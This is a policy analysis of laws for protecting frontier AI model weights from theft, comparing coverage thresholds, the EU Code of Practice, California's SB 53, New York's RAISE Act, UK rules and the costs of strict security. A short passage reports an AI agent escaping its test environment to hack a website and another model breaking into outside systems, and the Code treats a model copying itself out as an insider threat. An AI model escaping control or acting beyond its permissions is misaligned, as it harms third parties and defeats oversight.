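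Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* stresses that taking part is optional. The order says that nothing in its provisions on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the White House had finished the framework on time.

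The order does not require a developer to protect its model's weights. Its tests measure what a model can do to other people's computers, so a model could get the highest score even if its developer kept the weights on a poorly secured server. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk, but as conditions for giving the government access.

A later security law could still build on the process officials now have for identifying models with dangerous hacking abilities, with Congress attaching a security duty to the models identified. The order's ban on licensing would not prevent this, since a President cannot limit what Congress may enact. But the ban does suggest that the administration would resist a law that made security a condition of release. A law that set security requirements for storing and handling weights, without giving an agency power over releases, might meet less opposition.

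### Four ways to decide who is covered

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the usual threshold. S.5616 set it at 10^26 operations. The main advantage for security is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, so it can have protections ready by then.

The threshold of 10^26 operations has little scientific basis. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research has found models above it to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. California legislators had used the same figure in a 2024 bill as a rough way to catch the next generation of models. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed that bill, OpenAI released the first version of o1 and the much smaller o1-mini. Both gained ability by spending more time on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan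 think o1-mini was almost certainly under the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

Deciding which operations count toward the threshold is also difficult. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the final training run, 1 × 10^25 on a failed attempt, and 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data with another model. Counting only the final run puts the model under the threshold, while counting everything puts it over, at 1.1 × 10^26. A developer that wanted to avoid the law could argue that only the final run should count.

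The threshold becomes less accurate over time for two reasons. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models cross it. Better methods also reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so capable models can fall below it. RAND cites a historical trend in which the computing needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about an eighth as many in two years.

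Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to determine coverage by **company size** instead. Their example is a law covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with banking, where regulators supervise the institution because its products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve individual products, which don't change after they leave the factory.

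The comparison works well for theft, because a spy may go after algorithmic insights, a half-trained model or a badly managed contractor's password, and a rule that applies to one finished model can miss all of these. A threshold based on company spending is also easier for legislators to keep up to date, since the group of companies that meet it changes more slowly than their models do. It exempts small companies, which is a weakness if one of them builds something dangerous.

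**A model's abilities** are closest to what the law is trying to control. Under RAND's statutory approach, developers would register their models and assess them before the regulator assigned each to a tier by risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using dangerous abilities to decide whether the law applies at all, because a developer could avoid the law by not looking for them. Abilities also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure and a thief can already copy the model's files.

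This objection is much weaker if the law already covers a company for some other reason. The law can then require the company to run the tests, with the results determining only how much security each model needs. The NSA's classified tests could serve this purpose for hacking, but a separate test would have to cover biological weapons and automated AI research.

**Naming companies** is the most precise method. Biden's list of systemically important entities was a step in this direction, and an ANCHOR-CI council would in effect be another. A named company cannot avoid the law by splitting a training run or moving spending to a subsidiary. But officials could leave out a favoured company or add one that had annoyed them, so such a law needs published criteria and a right of appeal.

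### How the thresholds sort three developers

The three developers below are invented.

| | Large developer | Start-up | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on AI research and development | $20 billion | $150 million | $800 million |
| Computing used to train its best model | 10^27 operations | 4 × 10^25 operations | 2 × 10^26 operations |
| Can the model seriously help a hacker? | Yes | Yes, because the company trained it for security testing | Yes, about as much as other models that anyone can download |

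The next table shows which of them each threshold would cover.

| Threshold | Large developer | Start-up | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| More than $1 billion a year | Covered | Missed | Not covered |
| Dangerous hacking ability | Covered | Covered, if somebody tests the model | Covered |
| Named by an official | Covered | Missed until an official notices it | Depends on the official |

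Every method covers the large developer, but the methods differ in what they require it to protect. Under a compute threshold, the developer would have to guard its biggest model but could leave a smaller one, perhaps just as good at hacking, with ordinary protection. A company threshold would cover both models and the company's know-how, but it would probably require too much security for some models, such as SL4 for a cheap model that sorts customers' emails. The law should therefore set the security level for each model, even if it decides coverage by company.

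The start-up is the hardest case. Its model is worth stealing, but neither of the two thresholds that are easiest to administer would cover it. If the start-up were covered, it would need a security team of about 100 people to meet SL4. At an assumed $400,000 a person, the team would cost $40 million a year, more than a quarter of what the company spends on research and development. It may be better to let the start-up keep its weights at a secure site run by a larger company or the government. The pilot sites that the Institute for Progress proposed could serve this purpose.

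A duty to keep weights secret makes no sense once the open-weight developer has published them. The compute and ability thresholds would both impose that duty unless the law made an exception. The company threshold would not, but only because this developer spends less than $1 billion. It would have covered Meta when Meta was publishing Llama models, if Meta spent more than that.

Some security duties would still make sense for open-weight developers. An attacker who tampered with the files just before release would corrupt every downloaded copy, so the developer should sign the published copy and control who can change the weights. The developer should also protect an unreleased model until testing is complete. If the tests show that the model is too dangerous to publish, its weights need the same protection as those of a closed model. The law should explicitly end the duty of secrecy when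 a developer lawfully publishes the weights. Otherwise a regulator might treat publication as a security breach, and a law against theft would ban open-weight models without Congress having debated a ban.

### Combining the thresholds

Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for mixed triggers, which would work better than any single trigger. Company spending could determine who is covered from the start, which would bind the largest developers before they train their next model. Each model's expected abilities, and later its test results, could determine how strict its security requirements are. An agency could also have the power to add a smaller developer by name if its model was as dangerous as those already covered, but it would have to give the developer written reasons and time to comply.

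Anyone who holds a covered developer's model weights should also have to protect them to the same standard as the developer. This should include the operator of a data centre that the developer rents, and a customer that receives an early copy, as one of Mistral's did before its 2024 leak. A business that fine-tunes a model through the developer's service without receiving the weights should have no such duty.

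A start-up that kept quiet about a dangerous model would still escape this arrangement. The agency could reduce the problem by testing any developer's model for free and promising security help to those that come forward. Critical infrastructure status would be useful here, because the help it brings is worth far more to a company with a few security engineers than to one with hundreds.

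## Comparing the security duties already set in the EU, California, New York and the UK

The EU already requires developers of the most capable AI models to protect them from theft, without first designating the models as critical infrastructure. California requires large developers to publish a security plan and follow it, and New York will do much the same from January 2027. The UK has designated data centres as critical infrastructure, but it has no law specifically on how developers protect their model weights. None of the four explicitly requires developers to withstand attacks by foreign intelligence agencies.

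| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Normally those that train a model with more than 10^25 operations | Those that use more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year | Close to California's | None as such |
| Duty to secure weights | Direct | To follow the developer's own plan | To follow the developer's own plan | None |
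| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Data centres designated in September 2024 |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None from designation |

### The EU's duty to protect the model

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models that are among the most capable and could do harm on a large scale. The developer must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

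The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A start-up that trained a dangerous hacking model with 4 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's duty but not California's. The act also covers American companies that offer their models in the EU.

Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, although following it is not conclusive proof. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not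 sign, so it must show in some other way that any model it has with systemic risk complies with Article 55.

### Which attackers the Code covers

Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include at least three groups:

- **Outside attackers who do not work for a state.** The Code describes them as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That is almost exactly the attacker in RAND's SL3.
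- **Insiders**, including senior managers, researchers and industrial spies who have got themselves hired. The Code also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out.
- **"Other expected threat actors"**, which the Code does not define.

States could belong in the third group, since a developer that says publicly that foreign governments want its models can hardly claim not to expect attacks from them. But the Code doesn't specify a budget or skill level for such an attacker, so a signatory could promise to resist only a state's cheapest operations.

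Even the minimum may be hard to meet if the disputed reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 are correct. Anthropic's public standard also leaves out sophisticated insiders, while the Code's definition includes spies among the staff. Signatories send the AI Office a fuller report than they publish, so Anthropic may have given the office a broader goal than its public one.

### What signatories have to do

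The Code lists security measures under five headings. Some are ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor login, email filtering and regular software updates. The more specific ones protect the weights of unreleased models:

- The developer keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy, and gets an alert if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device.
- It encrypts stored weights and decrypts them only into temporary memory.
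- It limits how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, and reviews access at least every six months.
- It checks the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or change the weights.
- It hires outside reviewers and stages mock attacks, as appropriate to the risk, and periodically tests staff integrity.

The list also includes confidential computing "as appropriate". RAND put that technology and integrity tests at SL4, so a few of the Code's measures go beyond what RAND's levels call for against the attackers the Code names. But the Code omits nearly all of RAND's numbers. It calls for limits on direct access to the weights and mentions limits on an interface's output, but doesn't specify how many people may have access or how much data the interface may release.

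A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase in measures as a model becomes more capable. The resulting level of security therefore depends heavily on whether the AI Office can judge a developer's substitutes.

The Code requires a signatory to forecast when it will have a model in a higher risk tier and to describe, in general terms, the security each tier needs. It doesn't set a date by which the signatory must start building that security. An EU official could learn from the forecast that a developer expects a dangerous model in a year and has no suitable data centre, but the security commitment sets no deadline for fixing the problem.

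The Code's duty to keep weights secure ends when the developer publishes or securely deletes them. It also does not apply to a model that is "inferior" to at least one model anyone can download. With open models only months behind the closed frontier, a developer could soon claim this exemption for many older models. The Code doesn't say which capabilities to compare, so the AI Office should require the comparison to include dangerous ones.

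### Enforcement in the EU so far

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the Commission calls talks with developers "a first tool of choice", and says most of the relevant companies have signed the Code and are implementing it. That statement is evidence that developers are participating, but only weak evidence that their model weights are safe.

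The first formal requests went out later that month. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, and how they stop people or AI from stealing a model. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that only some developers of the most advanced models received requests, and that Virkkunen would not name them. A company that ignores a request can get a second one, and then a fine for failing to answer.

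*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. It was looking into two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. In the other, an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations.

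By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced a fine for poor model security.

Nobody stole weights in either incident, but the outcome could decide how well the AI Act protects them. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers say this exemption puts the two incidents out of the Commission's reach. If they are right, a developer could make the same argument after the theft of an unreleased model.

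The Code takes the opposite view. Signatories accept duties during development as well as after release, and the Code's most detailed measures are for unreleased weights. But a voluntary code cannot widen the law behind it. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the unreleased model was closely related to one already on sale.

### California's duty to follow a plan

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had annual revenues over $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

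The law sets no minimum standard for that security. A developer could comply by writing that it aims to stop criminals but not state-backed attackers, and then keeping to that. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability, which is a fair description of its security provisions.

The law also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer promises in its framework that two people will approve every copy of the weights, then lets one person approve a copy alone, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may respond by promising less, because a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. The law lets them black out details in the published version to protect trade secrets and their own security.

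SB 53 also allows a company to weaken its framework. The company must review the framework once a year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, and it must give reasons for a material change. The law would therefore not have prevented a retreat like Anthropic's in February 2026.

In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and disputed the group's reading of the framework. The complaint concerned the risk of the model misbehaving, not the theft of weights, but a complaint about security would also depend heavily on how the company had worded its framework.

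SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the rule is much narrower than that term suggests. The theft of model weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the law defines such a risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares, including the developer's own, is not damage for this purpose and would not trigger a report.

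When an incident qualifies, the developer must report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California requires large developers to send its emergency office regular assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These assessments could reveal that a dangerous unreleased model exists, but the law doesn't require the office to approve the model's security.

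### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law in most respects, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the duty to publish a framework and comply with it. As in California, the developer's own security plan sets the standard for protecting its model weights.

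New York's law differs from California's mainly in supervision. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks' cybersecurity. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 was considerably stronger on theft than the final law. It required written protections against unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors", and made the theft of weights a reportable incident if there was evidence that it had increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Hochul's amendments replaced most of this with wording modelled on California's. A state that wants to improve on the New York and California laws could start from the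 June 2025 text.

The California and New York laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Developers can avoid writing a separate plan for each government. METR (2025) drafted a sample framework that combines the requirements of the EU Code and SB 53.

### The UK's designation of data centres

The UK started by designating data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, giving them the same status as energy and water. The designation put no new security duties on operators, but the government promised a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, and better coordination with the emergency services in a crisis.

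The British definition would suit model weights better than the American one. It covers assets whose "loss or compromise" would seriously damage essential services or national security, and weights are compromised if someone steals a copy, even if the original still works. But ministers designated data centres, not models or their developers, so a frontier developer benefits only if its weights are in a British data centre.

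The government needed legislation to impose duties, and it introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in November 2025, 14 months after the designation. The bill as introduced would set security requirements for data centres, generally those with at least 1 megawatt of capacity, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. It would also cover companies that manage other firms' IT, and let regulators designate critical suppliers. Many of the detailed requirements depend on later regulations, so anyone assessing a British case would first need to check which duties have started.

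The bill does not make training a frontier model a regulated activity. It could still cover a developer that runs a large enough data centre in Britain or that a regulator names as a critical supplier. Cloud companies already have duties under regulations from 2018. A developer that sells online access to its models might conceivably count as a cloud company, but that would stretch a definition written for rented computing power. If a British developer trained its model in a rented data centre abroad, the bill might not cover the model's weights at all.

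The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* sets baseline security principles for developers and for organisations that use AI. It is voluntary, and DSIT, the department responsible for technology, intended it as the basis for a global standard.

### One theft under four laws

Suppose a hacker copies the weights of a frontier model from a developer's servers on 1 February 2027, and the security team finds out on 11 February. The developer is American, earns $20 billion a year, has signed the EU Code and sells the model in all four places. Nobody has been hurt. The fines below are legal maximums.

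| | Who must be told | Deadline | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 16 February | Up to $600 million |
| California | Nobody yet | None yet | Up to $1 million for each breach of the developer's own plan |
| New York | Probably nobody yet | None yet | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| UK | Nobody, unless the servers are in a data centre with duties under the new legislation | If so, 24 hours for a first notice and 72 hours for a full report | Under the bill as introduced, up to £17 million or 4 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher |

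The ten days do not affect the EU deadline, which runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. That is reasonable for an honest company, but it gives a company with poor monitoring no reason to improve it.

The EU deadline comes from the Code, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the "exfiltration" of weights by an unauthorised person. The first report must describe what happened, who was affected and what the developer is doing about it. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

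A developer that had not signed the Code would have more room to argue that it need not report the theft. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and a theft that only copies the model has caused none of these yet. Even a signatory might point out that the Code's deadlines apply when "the involvement of their model" led to the breach, wording that fits a stolen model poorly. But the Code's definition of exfiltration clearly includes theft by outsiders, so a signatory that did not report it would be taking a large risk.

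The $600 million is 3 per cent of the developer's turnover. The Commission could impose it only if it found that the developer had intentionally or negligently broken the act, for instance by leaving weights unencrypted or reporting late. A theft alone would not be enough. Even a tenth of that fine would be 60 times California's maximum for a single violation.

In California, the developer could owe a penalty even though nobody has to report the theft to the state. If the thief got in because the company had ignored its published access rules, the company broke the law when it ignored them, but the attorney general might never find out. An employee could report the theft, and SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but that is a poor substitute for a duty to report.

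If someone uses the stolen copy in April to attack a hospital's computers and patients are injured, the theft will have resulted in bodily injury. California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour reporting periods would then start once the developer discovered that the attack used the stolen copy. The developer may find this hard to discover, because it has no record of what the thief asked the copy to do. By then the state would also have lost two months in which it could have warned hospitals.

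In the UK, the result depends almost entirely on where the servers are. If they are in a covered data centre near London, its operator would have to consider whether the breach was serious enough to report to its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre. The bill's data centre duties don't apply to servers in Texas, even if the developer has its headquarters in London. If the thief also took personal data, such as customers' conversations, data protection law in both the EU and the UK would generally require notice to a regulator within 72 hours.

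### Protection against states

The EU AI Act shows that a government can require developers to secure AI models without first designating the models as critical infrastructure. The act bases the duty on the danger a model poses, so no one has to show that the country would suffer if the model stopped working. Congress could do the same and avoid the US definition of critical infrastructure, which refers to "incapacity or destruction" and so does not cover copying a model.

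The Code also describes an attacker by skill, time and budget, which is a usable approach for a legal text. A drafter could turn this definition into a requirement for SL4 by inserting RAND's figures for that level and deleting the word "non-state". The obligation would then be clear, though not easy to meet.

The AI Office could try to reach a similar result without new legislation by arguing that spy agencies are "expected threat actors" for any frontier developer. Anthropic says no frontier developer has closed the gaps in its defences against states, so if the office took the phrase literally, it might find that every leading signatory falls short of its Security Goal. The office is more likely to press for gradual improvement, at least until a case requires it to define "adequate".

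EU and California regulators also cannot provide the US intelligence and security clearances that would help a developer reach this level of defence. Working closely with the US government might limit what the EU can check, because the Code lets developers redact their reports to the AI Office where national security law requires it.

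## Weighing the cost and the delay

For a large frontier developer, the delays caused by strict security are a bigger problem than the expense. The biggest companies can pay for guards, vetting and special buildings, but they can't easily make up the hours their researchers spend waiting for approval. A small developer may struggle more with the expense.

Mitch and colleagues record the main worries that compulsory security could slow innovation, keep small companies out of the market and help developers in China that don't face the same duties. Companies also object to overlapping rules. These objections are much weaker against SL3 than against SL5, because SL3 mostly requires what a well-run company would want anyway, while SL5 would change how researchers work every day.

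### What security costs in money

The available figures measure very different things:

| Item | Cost | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents under CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | $1.4 billion for industry over 11 years | Any actual protection |
| A security team of 100, as RAND suggests for SL4 | $40 million a year, at an assumed $400,000 a person | Buildings, hardware and lost research time |
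| Opening a 100-megawatt data centre a year late | More than $500 million over its life | The security measures themselves |
| Full-scale, government-owned SL5 sites | Tens of billions of dollars | How much is for security |

CISA's 2024 proposal estimated that CIRCIA would cost $2.6 billion in total, split between industry and government. Industry's share is about $400 a year for each of the 316,000 organisations CISA expected to cover. That pays for reading the rule, keeping records and filing reports, so it doesn't show how much it would cost to keep intruders out.

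The SL4 team would cost Anthropic about 0.06 per cent of its annualised revenue, which SemiAnalysis reported as $65 billion in August 2026. It would cost the start-up in the earlier example more than a quarter of its research budget. The share of spending that one company devotes to security is therefore a poor guide to what another can afford.

Utilities' spending on the power grid's mandatory cyber standards would also be a poor guide to a frontier developer's costs. Utilities have to protect equipment spread over many sites, and many of them can recover approved costs through regulated prices. A frontier developer has far fewer sites to defend but no guaranteed way to pass on the cost.

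Nevo's estimate of tens of billions does not separate the cost of the security features from that of the buildings, power supply and chips that any large data centre needs. A legislator needs to know how much more a secure site costs than an ordinary one of the same size, and that difference must be less than the full price. A developer planning a secure site could get quotes for both versions, and an official should ask to see them.

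Construction delays may cost more than the materials. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a 100-megawatt US data centre would lose more than 5 per cent of its total value if it opened a year late. If the loss is proportional to the delay, taking three extra months to install shielding would cost about $125 million. The cost of delay is another reason to settle the security design early, and to require the features that take longest to build only at sites that will hold the most dangerous models.

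### How isolation slows researchers

The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes an isolated network that would delay some research work. Today, a researcher who finds a useful dataset online can download it and start work. On the isolated network, the data would first wait in a separate area while software scanned it for malicious content and a person reviewed it.

Running code would also take longer. Inside a weight enclave, the part of the network where machines handle the most sensitive weights, every program has to pass tests and receive a digital signature before it can run. If that took 15 minutes and a researcher changed a program eight times a day (both invented figures), they would spend two hours a day waiting. The rule covers training, fine-tuning and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), so it would slow some safety research too.

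Vetting delays new staff. Under the draft, the most trusted employees and their references are interviewed. If a developer hired 200 researchers a year and each waited three months for clearance, it would lose 50 person-years of work a year, unless the researchers could do something less sensitive in the meantime. Some candidates would also turn down a job with intensive monitoring and restrictions that continue after they leave.

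Good design can recover some of this time. Software can test and sign routine changes quickly, and researchers can try ideas on small models outside the enclave. The draft places experiments run by AI models in the less restricted part of the network. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, so people who know how these companies work have at least considered the practical problems. But the Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges that reaching SL5 while staying productive would take "unprecedented coordination" across the industry.

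The cost will also change as developers automate research. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of a frontier model to come more from research inside the company and less from sales to customers. Cutting the secure site off from customers would then matter less than it would today, but an hour's delay at the site would matter more.

A developer could measure the slowdown at a pilot site by giving two similar teams the same project, putting one under the restrictions, and comparing how long they take.

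### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a set of laws for frontier developers and described what the company was already doing voluntarily (Amodei, 2026). It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developer intends.

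The passage, which appears in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), describes six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

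The company also gave up some of its research capacity. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams advancing the frontier to projects including alignment.

The delay is an imperfect measure of the burden of security, because it also served alignment and other research could continue while pretraining was on hold. But it weakens the claim that competition makes any unilateral delay impossible. Anthropic gave a similar reason for loosening its own policy in February.

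Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought the delay made the company a safer investment, or they may have been reacting to something else. Anthropic had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, so the rise is weak evidence that security pays for itself.

### When slower research is worth it

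The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose better security slows a developer's research by 10 per cent, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose also that a theft would wipe out a six-month lead over foreign competitors.

If the security cuts the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points, it saves an average of 20 per cent of six months, or 1.2 months, which equals the delay it causes. Judged on lead alone, it is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance by more than 20 points. That is a demanding test, and the earlier worked example fails it, because cutting the chance from 10 to 2 per cent would save about half a month of lead and cause a delay more than twice as long.

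The result depends heavily on the slowdown and the size of the lead:

| Slowdown | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 10 per cent | 40 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| 20 per cent | 80 points | 40 points | 20 points |

A country with a short lead has less to protect, so security measures must cut the risk of theft by more to justify the same slowdown. The claim that China is close behind therefore implies that a theft would erase a smaller lead. Better tools for testing and signing code might halve the slowdown, which would help as much as doubling the lead.

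The calculation so far leaves out harm to the public. To include it, suppose that each month of lead is worth $2 billion to the country. The slowdown then costs $2.4 billion a year, and a theft that erased the lead would cost $12 billion, not counting public harm. The next table adds that harm, using two figures from the earlier example. The lower figure assumes that an equivalent open-weight model arrives six months after the theft.

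| Public harm from a theft | Cut needed to justify the slowdown | Cut needed if the security also costs $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 28 points |
| $12.5 billion | About 10 points | About 14 points |
| $50 billion | About 4 points | About 5.5 points |

Security that cuts the chance of theft by 8 percentage points fails the test in the first two rows and passes in the third. If a month of lead were worth $5 billion instead, the reduction required in the third row would rise to 7.5 points without the direct cost and almost 9 with it, so the same security would pass only if the direct cost were left out. A strict rule makes sense for a model that could do great public harm, but is much harder to justify for one whose theft would mainly help a competitor.

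Several of these assumptions could be wrong. A thief who copies one model may not know how to build the next, so the developer could regain its lead. But an intruder who stayed hidden could take every new model. The slowdown also adds up to six months after five years at 10 per cent, as much time as the developer would have lost to the theft.

The calculation also treats faster progress as purely good, which some developers no longer believe. Amodei's plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to develop the next one. Even one such wait is longer than the 1.2 months a developer would lose to security over a year in this example. A company that wants the government to impose such waits can't easily argue that the security delay is unacceptable.

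### Losing ground to China

The objection about China is more serious when only American developers slow down. If a Chinese developer trains at full speed while its American competitors wait for code to be signed, it can catch up without stealing anything. A common security duty prevents American companies from gaining an advantage over one another by skimping on security, but it doesn't slow Chinese developers.

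The lead might shrink by less than 1.2 months a year, though. To the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, through distillation or published work, slower progress in the United States would slow them too. No good public estimate of this effect exists.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. He also wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety.

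The first part of his answer is sound but limited. A country can protect its lead by slowing a competitor as well as by speeding up, but this argument makes the case for security depend partly on other policies. If Washington relaxed its chip controls, a Chinese thief could make better use of stolen weights, which would strengthen the case for security. Chinese developers could also train more models of their own, which would make any American slowdown more damaging.

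### Small developers and "regulatory capture"

Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would shut out its competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large developers can bear the fixed costs of such rules, particularly if they sell only one family of models. He thinks the plan would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses are adopting.

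Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about an earlier bill, which he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

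He is right about fixed costs. A 100-person security team costs a small company almost as much as it costs a large one. He is probably also right that a fixed threshold will cover more companies every year. The EU uses the same figure, but it can exempt a model that turns out not to pose systemic risk.

The argument about custom models is much weaker against a duty to protect weights. A business that adapts a model for its own paperwork holds nothing that a foreign intelligence agency badly wants. Congress can exempt it by limiting the duty to companies that train frontier models or hold their weights.

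Sacks's objection is harder to answer when a start-up builds a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen counter that AI safety advocates have long pointed to the risks of smaller models, especially ones people can download and customise. The developer's size doesn't matter to a thief, so shared secure sites would suit such a company better than an exemption.

Some supporters of regulation also suspect regulatory capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's claim that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A company can sincerely want a rule and still benefit when the rule burdens its competitors, so its motive doesn't show whether the rule is good.

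Officials should suspect regulatory capture if a rule requires a product that only one company sells, or makes new entrants pay for an audit before they earn anything. Developers will have to help write the technical standards, because few other people understand their systems. The agency should therefore publish its drafts, take comments from start-ups and outside experts, and give reasons for what it adopts.

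### What developers have asked for

The industry is divided over how binding the rules should be, who should enforce them and whether states should keep their own laws.

| Company | Position |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Binding duties, including protection of weights, and government power to block training or releases |
| OpenAI | Compulsory testing before release, without a power to block, and a federal law that replaces state ones |
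| Google DeepMind | Support for an international agreement that humans must always control AI |
| Microsoft | Support for regulation in general |
| Meta | Refused to sign the EU Code |
| Nvidia and co-signatories | Support for open-weight models |

Anthropic has made the most specific request on security. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted Congress to require protection for model weights and training infrastructure, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue and increased for repeat violations. Amodei's November plan has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over how fast the frontier advances. As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

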